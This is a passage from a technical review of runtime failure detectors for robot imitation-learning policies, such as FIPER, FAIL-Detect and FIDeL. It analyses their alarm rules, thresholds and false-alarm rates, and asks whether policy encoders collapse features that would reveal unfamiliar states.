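The experimenters tried thresholds based on successful rollouts from the original scene (30 for the towel) and thresholds based on successful rollouts from the altered scene (17 for the crumpled towel). Most scores did worse with the original-scene thresholds, and at times almost every successful rollout triggered an alarm. In the crumpled-towel test, a detector that flagged all 50 rollouts would raise 21 correct alarms and 29 false ones.

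Xu and colleagues reply that the robot often moved slowly or jerkily when it succeeded in altered scenes, and they suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable, since an operator may well want to know when a robot barely manages its task. But they had defined success by the result, a towel folded twice and pushed to the corner, and they report no separate measure of quality. One way to test their explanation would be to have people rate the successful rollouts without knowing the scores, then check whether the worst-rated rollouts had the highest scores.

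The old thresholds still worked well after the simulated camera bump, according to Xu and colleagues, even though the camera moved in every altered rollout. They say the real-robot results differed because those policies were more sensitive to the changes. A change in the scene therefore doesn't always produce useless alarms, but an engineer can't tell in advance which changes will. Each time the scene changes, someone has to notice and then collect successful rollouts from the new scene to reset the threshold.

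### FIPER's second condition

FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is meant to avoid false alarms in unfamiliar states by requiring high action uncertainty as well as a high RND-OE score. If a towel is crumpled in an unfamiliar way but the policy's folding actions have low uncertainty, FIPER should not raise an alarm.

This uncertainty is hard to measure because a competent policy can have several good options. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its plans for the same scene will vary widely, even though each plan is fine.

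FIPER therefore uses entropy. At every policy call it samples a batch of $B$ action chunks, between 30 and 256 depending on the task. For each of the $H$ future steps in the chunk, it divides the predicted gripper positions into cells of a fixed size and counts how many samples fall into each. With $p_c^i$ for the share of samples in cell $c$ at future step $i$, the action-chunk entropy (ACE) is

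$$\text{ACE} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_c p_c^i \log_2 p_c^i.$$

Suppose a single coordinate at a single future step is divided into cells 2 cm wide. If half of the samples lie 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half lie 10 cm to the right, the standard deviation is 10 cm and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the standard deviation is less than 5 cm, but the entropy is 3 bits. The clear choice between two routes is therefore more uncertain than the vague plan when measured by variance, but less uncertain when measured by entropy.

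Using a separate histogram for each future step keeps the number of cells manageable. A histogram over whole chunks would need far more samples than a graphics card can produce in time.

With $\eta_O$ and $\eta_A$ for the windowed sums of the novelty and entropy scores, and $\gamma_O$ and $\gamma_A$ for their thresholds, FIPER raises an alarm at step $t$ only if

$$\eta_O(t) > \gamma_{O,t} \quad\text{and}\quad \eta_A(t) > \gamma_{A,t}.$$

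### What the joint rule gains and loses

The joint rule raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. If those thresholds stay fixed, adding the second condition therefore cannot increase false alarms or detections.

The 1,000 rollouts from the ceiling example show how large both effects can be. Suppose high action uncertainty occurs in 90% of failures and 20% of successes, whether or not the state is familiar. Suppose also that when a rollout has both an unfamiliar state and high uncertainty, the two occur at the same time.

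| Alarm rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Uncertainty alone | 90% | 20% | 53% |
| Both | 54% | 2% | 87% |
| Either | 96% | 28% | 46% |

The joint rule eliminates most false alarms but misses nearly half of the failures. An engineer can lower both thresholds to catch some of the missed failures, because one score crossing its threshold by chance no longer triggers an alarm.

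The rule also requires both scores to be high at the same time. If novelty is above its threshold only at steps 5 to 8 and entropy only at steps 12 to 15, no alarm occurs. Summing each score over a window of steps makes an overlap more likely, but the joint alarm still can't come before the slower score crosses its threshold.

The joint rule misses confident failures. A robot that keeps pushing steadily against a jammed drawer may have low action entropy throughout, so the alarm will not trigger however novel its state is. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erratic failures from failures to make progress on the task. Its system, Sentinel, detects erratic failures from inconsistent actions and runs a separate detector in parallel for lack of progress. This design suits detectors that cover different failures, whereas FIPER's rule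 suits two imperfect signs of the same failure.

FIPER includes a proof that if conformal prediction limits each score's false-alarm rate to $\delta$, the joint rule's rate is also at most $\delta$, because a joint alarm requires an entropy alarm. Like other conformal guarantees, this one doesn't cover successes in unfamiliar scenes, even though the joint rule is meant to avoid false alarms there.

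### FIPER on five tasks

FIPER's simulated tasks are Sorting, Stacking and PushT, and its real ones are the pretzel and the chair. In Sorting, a robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colour. Stacking counts as a success once one of three blocks is in the target area. The table compares FIPER with a detector that uses ACE alone.

| Task | What the experimenters altered | Test rollouts | ACE alone: detections / false alarms | FIPER: detections / false alarms |
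|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | block sizes, box positions | 400 | 76% / 46% | 75% / 43% |
| Stacking | block sizes, target position | 800 | 84% / 39% | 84% / 38% |
| PushT | size and shape of the T | 300 | 99% / 57% | 98% / 56% |
| Pretzel | position and twist of the rope | 20 | 100% / 36% | 100% / 30% |
| Chair | starting pose of the chair | 20 | 100% / 40% | 100% / 7% |
| Average | | | 92% / 44% | 92% / 35% |

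FIPER had the highest average balanced accuracy of the seven detectors, at 78%, compared with 74% for ACE alone. On the three simulated tasks, it beat the hypothetical detector that flags every altered scene by 3 to 15 percentage points. But ACE alone did almost as well on those tasks. FIPER's additional novelty requirement lowered the false-alarm rate by only one to three percentage points.

Three quarters of the average reduction in false alarms comes from the chair task. That task had only about 13 successful test rollouts, so the drop in its false alarm rate from 40% to 7% means about four fewer false alarms. The evidence that novelty adds useful information to action uncertainty is therefore weak.

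The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the joint rule, because each detector used the window and threshold type that suited it best. This is why FIPER could catch all the pretzel failures while RND-OE alone caught 77%, which would be impossible with the same thresholds. An ablation compares the rules more directly by requiring either both scores or just one to cross its threshold. Detection times are shares of the maximum rollout length, averaged over correct alarms.

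| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| both scores are high | conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| both scores are high | separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| either score is high | conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| either score is high | conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
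| either score is high | separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The first and fourth rows allow an estimate of the effect of requiring both scores. The novelty and entropy alarm rates must add up to at least the sum of the "both" and "either" rates. That sum is 170% for failures, so a single score catches at least 85% of them on average. It is 98% for successes, so a single score has an average false-alarm rate of at least 49%. If all the rows used the same windows, requiring both scores lowered the detection rate by at least 13 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by at least 33.

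*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* cites the 91% in the third row to support the claim that failures show in observations and actions at once. But the thresholds in that row are so loose that at least one score crossed its threshold in 95% of successful rollouts, and both did in 35%. The row with the conformal band is better evidence, because both scores crossed their thresholds in 72% of failures and only 16% of successes.

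FIPER's headline results use the loosest threshold, which sets a separate limit for each step. The proof doesn't apply to this threshold, so the share of successful rollouts with a false alarm could exceed 5%. If each of 20 policy calls had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful rollouts would have at least one. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring scores are similar.

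The experimenters also compared average scores across the four combinations of outcome and scene. Failed rollouts in unaltered scenes had clearly higher RND-OE scores than successful rollouts in altered ones. The embeddings therefore reflected the outcome more strongly than the change of scene, which favours the view that failure shows as departure from successful runs. The averages provide little evidence about early warning because they don't separate steps before a mistake from steps after it. They also don't show how much individual rollouts overlap. PCA-k-means's average scores also differed between successes and failures, but the method flagged 76% of successful rollouts.

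### Frozen reference data

FAIL-Detect and FIPER both compare the robot's current features with a fixed set of successful runs. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) argue that this causes false alarms whenever features drift for harmless reasons. A time-varying threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it is also based on those runs. Their detector, TIDE, checks whether each new action chunk agrees with the plan from one step earlier, so it doesn't need reference features.

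The detection tests used a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a knife in a toolbox and folding a towel. Although nobody disturbed the robot during these tests, the embedding-based scores often flagged successful rollouts. The table shows average false-alarm rates for two policies that differ in their action heads.

| Detector | ACT policy | Flow-matching policy |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 34% | 21% |
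| RND | 41% | 28% |
| Clustering | 53% | 39% |
| Mahalanobis | 65% | 52% |
| TIDE | 2% | 2% |

Towel folding was the hardest case. With the ACT policy, FAIL-Detect wrongly flagged 92% of the successful rollouts. Cloth behaves differently every time, so a successful fold can easily look unfamiliar. TIDE wrongly flagged 8% of the successful rollouts, but it caught only half of the failures.

Besides harmless drift, these false alarms may come from how the detectors were calibrated. Zheng and colleagues calibrated on ten successful rollouts and appear to have fitted the clustering and Mahalanobis scores to the same ten, which may be too few. For every detector except FAIL-Detect, they set the threshold so that 0.1% of individual frames exceed it. A 30-second rollout at 30 frames per second has 900 frames, so a successful one would contain about one such frame on average. These frames tend to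 occur close together, which reduces the share of successful rollouts with a false alarm, but the method doesn't limit that share. A larger reference set and a threshold based on whole rollouts might remove many of the false alarms while still comparing new rollouts with past successes.

The results also don't test the main proposals of the two earlier papers. The version of FAIL-Detect in the table uses an RND-based score instead of logpZO. The table includes only the novelty half of FIPER, because the ACT policy produces a single plan for each observation, so it has no action entropy to measure.

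### Filtering out harmless surprises

Another approach is to flag everything unusual with a novelty detector and then check whether it matters. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) do this in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* with a system called FIDeL, which uses camera images rather than the policy's embeddings.

FIDeL divides each image into patches and computes features for them with a pretrained vision network. From the demonstrations, it stores the average and spread of each patch's features at every time step. At runtime, it finds the stored step that best matches the current image, allowing for patches that have moved. If enough patches differ too much, it passes the case to Qwen2.5-7B, a vision-language model. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching demonstration image and a heatmap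 of the unusual regions, and classifies the deviation as harmless or a failure.

To test this, Rolland and colleagues collected BotFails, a dataset of ten household and workshop tasks that includes both harmless surprises, such as someone walking through the background, and failures, such as spilling a cup. They also recorded a robot soldering under a learned policy, where screws left on the work surface are harmless but dropping the soldering iron is a failure.

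The soldering data show how detecting novelty differs from detecting failure. The novelty detector was scored first on whether it found anything unusual, then on the same alarms with harmless surprises counted as normal. The share of normal frames it left unflagged was 23 percentage points lower the second time. With the vision-language model as a filter, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failure frames and left 74.8% of the others unflagged.

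Like FIPER, FIDeL raises an alarm only when two conditions are met, so the filter can only remove alarms. In Rolland and colleagues' soldering example, it removed many false alarms and a few correct ones. It also can't catch a failure that the first stage never flagged, such as pressing familiar buttons in the wrong order. And because the language model is slow, frequent harmless surprises would delay the monitor.

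### Defining novelty by its effect on the task

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, change what counts as out-of-distribution. Each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot drops an object and 0 if it lifts it. A new set of environments $\mathcal{D}'$ is out-of-distribution for a policy $\pi$ only if its expected cost is higher than in the training environments $\mathcal{D}$:

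$$C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) > C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi).$$

New lighting doesn't matter if a drone flies equally well in it, but denser obstacles do if they lead to more collisions.

The method first trains a policy with a guaranteed upper bound on its expected cost in the training environments. The bound is the average cost in $m$ training environments plus a margin,

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_2 + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}},$$

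where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong and $D_2$ measures how far training moved the policy from its starting point. With 1,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is at least 0.10. A policy that fails in 10% of its training environments therefore has a guaranteed failure rate of 20% at best.

Suppose this robot moves to a new workshop and fails in 6 of its first 10 attempts. If its true failure rate were 20%, the probability of 6 or more failures would be only 0.6%, so the workshop is very likely out-of-distribution. This is a simplified version of the tests that Farid and colleagues use. In their experiments with grasping robots and drones, a few attempts were enough to detect a shift.

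The method needs performance measurements from completed attempts, so it can't stop a robot before its first mistake in a new place. It also judges a set of environments rather than a single rollout. The crumpled towel would very probably count as out-of-distribution under this definition, since the robot's success rate was much lower than with the flat towel, even though most attempts still succeeded.

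## Do policy encoders keep unfamiliar states apart from familiar ones?

Even when unfamiliar states lead to failure, a novelty detector can find them only if their embeddings are unfamiliar too. Density models, distance scores and RND all rely on this condition, which does not hold when the encoder maps different inputs to nearly the same embedding, a problem called feature collapse.

### A glass in the gripper's path

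Suppose two numbers describe a scene: the gripper's position $g$ along its path, in centimetres, and the distance $b$ by which a glass juts into that path. Nobody put a glass there during the demonstrations, so $b$ was always 0. The encoder keeps only the gripper's position:

$$h(g, b) = g.$$

The clear scene (30, 0) and the scene with the glass (30, 5) both have the embedding 30, so any score computed from the embedding is the same for both, regardless of the formula or how many successful rollouts the engineer collects. A probe trained on labelled collisions could learn that rollouts sometimes fail at position 30, but it couldn't predict which ones. A latent dynamics model would forecast a clear path.

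The policy computes its actions from the same embedding, so it moves the gripper into the glass. If the score uses a single step, even the collision may not trigger an alarm, because a gripper stuck at 30 looks the same as one passing through 30.

Collapse can also be partial. If the encoder outputs $(g, 0.01\,b)$, the glass moves the embedding by 0.05. In Euclidean distance, this shift would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences of several centimetres in $g$. Mahalanobis distance could still detect it, provided the second feature is almost constant in successful runs.

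### Two bounds on distance

An encoder is distance-aware if distances between embeddings reflect distances between inputs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti and colleagues express this as a two-sided Lipschitz condition. For all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F(h(x_1), h(x_2)) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2),$$

where $d_I$ measures distance between inputs, $d_F$ measures distance between features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants.

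The lower bound prevents collapse. The two scenes in the example are 5 apart but their embeddings are 0 apart, so no positive $K_L$ satisfies the condition. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that the upper bound prevents small input changes from causing drastic changes in the features. If the encoder's output were $(g, 1000\,b)$, a measurement error of 0.01 cm in $b$ would move the embedding by 10, and the detector would raise alarms over noise.

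No encoder can meet both bounds for every possible image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, while an embedding usually has a few thousand, so some distinct images must have embeddings that are too close together. The condition is realistic only for images that a robot's cameras might produce, which vary in far fewer ways.

### Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation

The main remedies come from image classification. DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, classifies an image by how close its features are to a learned centre for each class. During training it adds the penalty

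$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2,$$

where $K_c(x)$ is the closeness to the centre of class $c$. A gradient near zero means that the output barely responds to the input, and a very large one means that it overreacts, so the penalty discourages both.

However, the length of a gradient doesn't show which input changes affect the output. The gradient of the gripper encoder $h(g, b) = g$ is (1, 0), which has length 1, so a penalty of this form would be zero even though $h$ doesn't depend on the glass.

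SNGP, by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues (2020), relies on the structure of the network instead. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers $r$, giving $x + r(x)$. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix in $r$ by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, and then scales it so that $r$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$. It follows that

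$$(1-c)\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \;\le\; \|x_1 + r(x_1) - x_2 - r(x_2)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

The residual connection carries the difference between the inputs forward, and $r$ changes too little between them to cancel it. Spectral normalisation alone would give only the upper bound.

The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors multiply. With $c = 0.5$ and eight blocks, two inputs at distance 1 can end up between 0.004 and 25.6 apart. The guarantee rules out complete collapse but allows distances to shrink by a factor of as much as 256.

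Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, uses the same combination and then fits a density to the features. It closely resembles the density detectors for robots, but it prepares its encoder for density estimation. The ResNet-18 in Diffusion Policy has residual connections, but its usual training puts no limit on $r$.

### How well the remedies hold up

SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the convolutions but not to the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features between convolutions. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation layers in trained ResNets can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. The condition $c < 1$ may then fail, so the lower bound may not hold either. The paper therefore extends spectral normalisation to these layers.

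*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) later reported that the residual connections account for most of the reduction in collapse. Adding the Lipschitz constraint improved OOD detection on simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex ones. In the same experiments, some features still collapsed when the network was trained to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy.

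*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) warns that a small Lipschitz constant can itself cause feature collapse, because it pulls all features closer together. In its toy example, networks with and without collapsed features had the same test accuracy, so accuracy doesn't reveal collapse. Similarly, a robot policy's high success rate doesn't show that its encoder would separate a scene with an unfamiliar object, such as a glass, from familiar scenes.

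A network designed so that an engineer can set both bounds directly may work better. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) presents such a network, which outperforms DUQ at recognising handwritten digits and letters as novel after training on pictures of clothing. These small greyscale images are very different from a robot's view of a kitchen.

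*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points to a more basic difficulty: the condition depends on the choice of input distance. In the earlier example of a nut falling out of the gripper, slightly brighter lights changed the image more than the fallen nut did. An encoder that preserved Euclidean pixel distances exactly would make the brighter lights register as almost twice as unusual as the nut. Distance awareness therefore helps a failure detector only if the input distance reflects what matters for the task, and researchers have not agreed on such a distance for camera images.

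### What imitation learning rewards

Imitation learning trains an encoder to support good predictions of the demonstrated actions. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FiberTune*, analyse what this leaves unprotected. Let $r$ be a policy's visual features, averaged over the image, and let $a(r)$ be the action computed from them. For a small change $\Delta r$,

$$a(r + \Delta r) \approx a(r) + J\,\Delta r,$$

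where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives. If $J\,\Delta r = 0$, the action stays the same to first order, and so does the training loss. Lin and colleagues call a set of representations that lead to the same action an action fiber. Movement along a fiber has no direct effect on the loss.

In the glass example, suppose the features are initially $(g, b)$ and the policy always moves the gripper towards a target at 40, so $a = 40 - g$. Then $J = (-1, 0)$, so the encoder can shrink $b$ to zero without making any training prediction worse.

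In real policies, the features can change in many directions with little effect on the action. If a policy maps 4,096 features to an action of seven numbers, at least 4,089 independent directions leave the action unchanged to first order at any given state. Different directions affect the action in different states, so fewer directions leave it unchanged in every state.

But an encoder may keep a detail even when losing it wouldn't raise the loss. An encoder pretrained on internet images probably represents glasses already, and fine-tuning erases that representation only if the weight changes that improve the actions happen to disturb it. An encoder trained from scratch on the demonstrations may never learn to represent glasses.

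### When ignoring detail helps

Some loss of detail improves a policy. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) studied policies that push a block into a target position. They sorted the training images into eight classes by whether the block had to move left or right, move up or down, and turn clockwise or counterclockwise. During training, the features within each class moved closer together relative to the distance between classes. This happened with a ResNet encoder and diffusion action head, the design used in Diffusion Policy. The clustering was slightly weaker but still present with 64 and 216 classes, so the features also reflected finer differences in the block's position.

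Qi and colleagues then pretrained the encoder to cluster in this way before training the whole policy on 100 demonstrations. For an O-shaped block, the average overlap with the target rose from 42% to 72%. On a real robot, successes rose from 5 to 8 out of 10 on a clear table, and from 6 to 9 out of 10 with eleven distracting objects and two paintings in view. An encoder that groups images by what the robot should do next can evidently ignore a lot of clutter usefully.

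The same property would help a failure detector. If putting a spatula beside the towel doesn't change the embedding, the spatula won't cause a false alarm in any score based on that embedding.

Ignoring a detail is dangerous if the demonstrators would have acted differently had they encountered it. Xu and colleagues' demonstrations of wiping up a spill included white and grey cloths. The robot should wipe the same way with either, so these demonstrations support ignoring the cloth's colour. Demonstrations without any glass in the gripper's path provide no evidence that a glass is harmless, yet the training loss allows the encoder to ignore it just as completely. In the block-pushing tests, the clutter was also present in the demonstrations used to train for that setting, so the results don't show how the encoder treats objects that weren't in its training data.

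A robot reaches for a full cup and an empty one in much the same way, and the difference only affects its actions when it tilts the cup. Lin and colleagues include details like this, which matter only later, among those that action training can compress. If the embedding during the reach doesn't encode whether the cup is full, a detector that relies on it can't give an early warning, even if later embeddings do encode it.

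### Scores that follow the gripper

Xu and colleagues observed that FAIL-Detect's learned scores sometimes followed the gripper opening more than the camera features, a possible sign of collapse. A detector like this could miss a visible problem until it affects the robot's movements.

However, the encoder may still have kept the visual information. FAIL-Detect appends the robot's state to the image features, so the score network receives the gripper opening directly. The network may have relied on the few state values because they were easier to model than hundreds or thousands of image features. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for score networks that make better use of the images. One could test whether the encoder lost the information by computing the score from the image features alone, using pairs of scenes in which the robot's state is identical.

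Their hardware tests suggest that the embeddings didn't collapse completely, since some scores flagged almost every successful rollout after a change of scene. But the robot also moved differently in those rollouts, often slowly or jerkily, so the scores may again have reflected the robot's movement rather than the scene.

### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Freezing a pretrained encoder to try to avoid collapse can make the policy much worse. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. With a frozen visual encoder, the policy succeeded in at most 5% of attempts in each of 13 altered conditions, compared with 23% to 81% when the encoder was trained as well.

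Freezing the encoder reduced success less in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), which uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. Average success on LIBERO was 77.2% with the encoder frozen and 97.0% with it fine-tuned. An encoder trained from random weights reached 78.1%, so pretraining helped only when the encoder was fine-tuned. A probe for action-relevant detail explained 81% of the variance with fine-tuned features and only 24% with frozen ones. Fine-tuning adds information that a policy needs, and some of that information, such as an object's exact position, should also help a failure detector.

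Kachaev and colleagues also measured what action training removes. They compared OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model it was built from, by asking both whether a picture contained a certain sign or shape, and where. Accuracy fell from 62% in PrismaticVLM to 24% in OpenVLA for public-information signs and from 59% to 40% for geometric shapes, but stayed at 69% for colours. The colour result makes it unlikely that OpenVLA had merely lost the ability to answer questions. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA could still recognise colours because they are useful for control and occur in robot data.

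Another comparison used the internal vectors for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" while PrismaticVLM and OpenVLA each processed a photo of the object. The three words formed separate clusters in PrismaticVLM but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. If the embeddings for a cup and a bottle are nearly the same, a failure detector that uses them could miss a common failure, in which the robot picks up the bottle by mistake. However, the plots use t-SNE, which can hide a separation that exists in the full space. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also relies on t-SNE plots to argue that direct fine-tuning damages visual features, and proposes freezing only part of the encoder.

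The loss looks much smaller when measured with a linear probe. Kachaev and colleagues trained one on OpenVLA's visual features to distinguish 100 kinds of objects, and its accuracy was 79.9% before task-specific fine-tuning and 77.5% after. OpenVLA had already trained on a large amount of robot data before this fine-tuning, so the comparison measures only the effect of the last stage of training.

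Most such tests concern object categories, but a failure detector often needs geometry. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly probed for semantic knowledge. It measured how well depth, the distance from the camera to each surface, can be read from a model's internal vectors, and found that action training makes depth harder to read from the late layers. A failure detector could use depth to tell whether a glass stands in the gripper's path or behind it.

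Lin and colleagues looked at how many directions the remaining visual detail occupies. They removed the feature directions that best predict the action and computed the effective rank of the rest,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Two directions with equal variance give a rank of 2, while variances of 4 and 0.25 give only 1.12. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 had effective ranks between 4 and 8, in a space of thousands of dimensions. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, had ranks of 35 and 40, so the degree of compression differs a lot between models.

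FiberTune adds two training objectives to counteract this. One aligns the leftover features with those of a frozen image model, and the other spreads their variance over more directions. In one LIBERO setting, FiberTune raised the effective rank of π0.5 from 7 to 78, but its success rate only from 92.4% to 93.4%. Two policies can therefore perform almost equally well even when one's features hold much more visual variety than the other's. The increase in rank is partly a direct result of the training objective, which rewards spread. Lin and colleagues compare two ways of fine-tuning rather than the same model before and after fine-tuning, so the low ranks may not be entirely due to fine-tuning.

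*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which OpenVLA was fine-tuned for a UR5 robot arm. The model reached perfect accuracy on its training data, but tests that included black images indicated that its predictions depended little on the camera image. Training had no validation step, so overfitting is a likely cause. The model's intermediate features may still have varied with the image, so this result doesn't show that its embeddings collapsed.

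### Measuring novelty before the robot moves

*VLA-Scope* comes closest to a direct test. It uses OpenVLA's embeddings of the first image and instruction, before the policy has chosen any action, so differences can't come from the robot's movements. The data contain 500 ordinary starts from ten LIBERO tasks and 1,400 altered ones, with changes to the background, camera, instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting pose.

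The cosine distance to the nearest ordinary embedding, a score based only on ordinary starts, separated altered from ordinary starts with a ROC-AUC of 82%. A linear classifier trained on both kinds reached 95%. This fine-tuned policy therefore keeps many unfamiliar scenes apart from familiar ones. The gap between the two scores suggests that some changes affect the embedding, but too little to stand out in a plain distance, as with the encoder that outputs $(g, 0.01\,b)$. The comparison also disadvantages the distance score, because each test task was missing from the reference data, which made even that task's ordinary starts somewhat unfamiliar, and because the classifier had trained on the same seven kinds of change.

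The classifier detected all of the camera changes but only 61% of the layout changes. Layout changes were also the least harmful, with a failure rate of 27.5%, compared with 77.5% for camera changes. Across all seven kinds of change, the policy failed in 45 of the 216 altered rollouts that the classifier missed (21%) and in 604 of the 1,184 that it detected (51%). This fits the view that encoders mostly drop harmless detail, but a monitor limited to the detected rollouts would have missed those 45 failures.

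The distance score in *VLA-FAIL* detects many failures from the last-layer features of fine-tuned π0.5 and X-VLA policies, which is further evidence against complete collapse. But it can miss others, such as ignored instructions, as we would expect if the features had partially collapsed.

There still seem to be few direct tests. *VLA-Scope* doesn't compare OpenVLA's embeddings before and after fine-tuning. Kachaev and colleagues do compare features before and after training on actions, and Lin and colleagues compare the features that two ways of fine-tuning produce, but neither group runs a novelty detector on those features in its main experiments. For diffusion policies, Qi and colleagues measure how familiar scenes cluster, but not where the encoder places unfamiliar ones. A more conclusive experiment would use photographs of the same scene with and without a new object, placed sometimes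 in the robot's path and sometimes well outside it. If fine-tuning shrank the change the object causes in the embedding only when the object was outside the path, the lost detail would be harmless. If it shrank the change equally in both cases, no score fitted to those embeddings could be relied on to detect an obstacle.

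## How the choice of layer and feature extractor changes detection

If an embedding no longer reflects an obstacle, a detector can instead compute its score from the camera images, a separate vision network, or an earlier or later layer of the policy.

| Source of the features | What they reflect | What they can miss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | everything in view, including lighting and noise | the instruction and the planned actions | Richter and Roy's autoencoder |
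| Separate pretrained vision network | objects and layout in general terms | whether the policy registered them | FIDeL, CheckVLA |
| The policy's own image encoder | visual detail that helped imitation | detail lost in training | FAIL-Detect, FIPER |
| Backbone layer of a VLA | images and instruction together | in π0, the joint angles and the plan | Podolinsky and colleagues |
| Layers that produce the actions | also the joint angles and the unfinished plan | detail lost in earlier layers | *SAFE* on π0, LLMD |

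A layer computed only from the one before it can't contain more information about the scene, but it can make that information easier to use. Suppose one feature is +1 when the instruction names the left compartment and −1 when it names the right, and another is +1 when the arm moves left and −1 when it moves right. The robot is making a mistake when the two differ, and no weighted sum of them separates the mistakes from the correct movements. If a later layer computes their product, a threshold at zero separates them. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the product from the earlier features, but it would need enough examples of both kinds of mistake.

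A separate vision network also has a timing advantage because it can process camera images that arrive between policy calls. CheckVLA's monitor used those extra images, so its lead over a probe on the policy's features doesn't show which features are better.

### What calibration guarantees for any layer

A poor layer doesn't have to cause more false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proves its false-alarm bound for a general score, without assumptions about the features behind it. For example, a detector could be calibrated on the highest score from each of 50 successful rollouts. If these and a new successful rollout are exchangeable, the new rollout's highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. For a 10% target false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 46th smallest calibration value. The new rollout exceeds it only if it ranks among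 the top five of 51, which has a probability of 9.8%.

The layer affects how many failures score above the threshold. On two hypothetical layers, A and B, the highest score in a successful rollout follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.28 gives 10% false alarms. In failed rollouts, the highest score has a mean of 2.5 on layer A and 1.8 on layer B, with the same standard deviation. A new tablecloth under the objects then raises every score by 1.5 on layer A and by 0.2 on layer B.

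| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, old tablecloth | 10% | 10% |
| Detections, old tablecloth | 89% | 70% |
| False alarms, new tablecloth | 59% | 14% |
| Detections, new tablecloth | 99.7% | 76% |

With the old tablecloth, choosing layer B over layer A lowers the detection rate by 19 percentage points without adding false alarms. With the new one, layer A raises an alarm in more than half of the successful rollouts. If the new tablecloth lowered layer A's scores by 1.5 instead of raising them, false alarms would almost disappear, but the detection rate would fall to 39%.

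This problem can't be seen in ROC-AUC measured within one scene. Changing the tablecloth adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so ROC-AUC stays at 96% for layer A and 90% for layer B. An engineer who compares layers by ROC-AUC should therefore also check the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

A poor layer can also delay an alarm. If a nut slips out of the gripper at step 40, the features of one layer may change at the next policy call, while those of another change only when the arm retries the grasp at step 55. A detector on either layer catches the failure, so the detection rate is the same, but the second leaves fewer steps for a correction.

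The false-alarm problem is large in practice. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated their probe on seen LIBERO-X tasks with a constant conformal threshold. With a target false-alarm rate of 20%, the average rate was 19% on seen tasks and 37% on unseen ones. With a target of 30%, the averages were 29% and 57%. They used the same layer throughout, so we can't tell whether another layer would have transferred better.

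### Raw images or policy embeddings

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* argues for using policy embeddings on the grounds that the encoder filters out irrelevant visual detail. In PushT, the encoder reduces a camera image of 786,432 numbers to an observation embedding of 64, and in the pretzel task it reduces 230,400 numbers to 512. Most of the discarded detail, such as shadows and sensor noise, is presumably irrelevant to the action.

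RND's worse results on raw images don't show that raw images are a worse input, because the detector may have had too little data. It had to learn to process images from 10 or 50 rollouts, whereas RND-OE reuses an encoder already trained on the policy's demonstrations.

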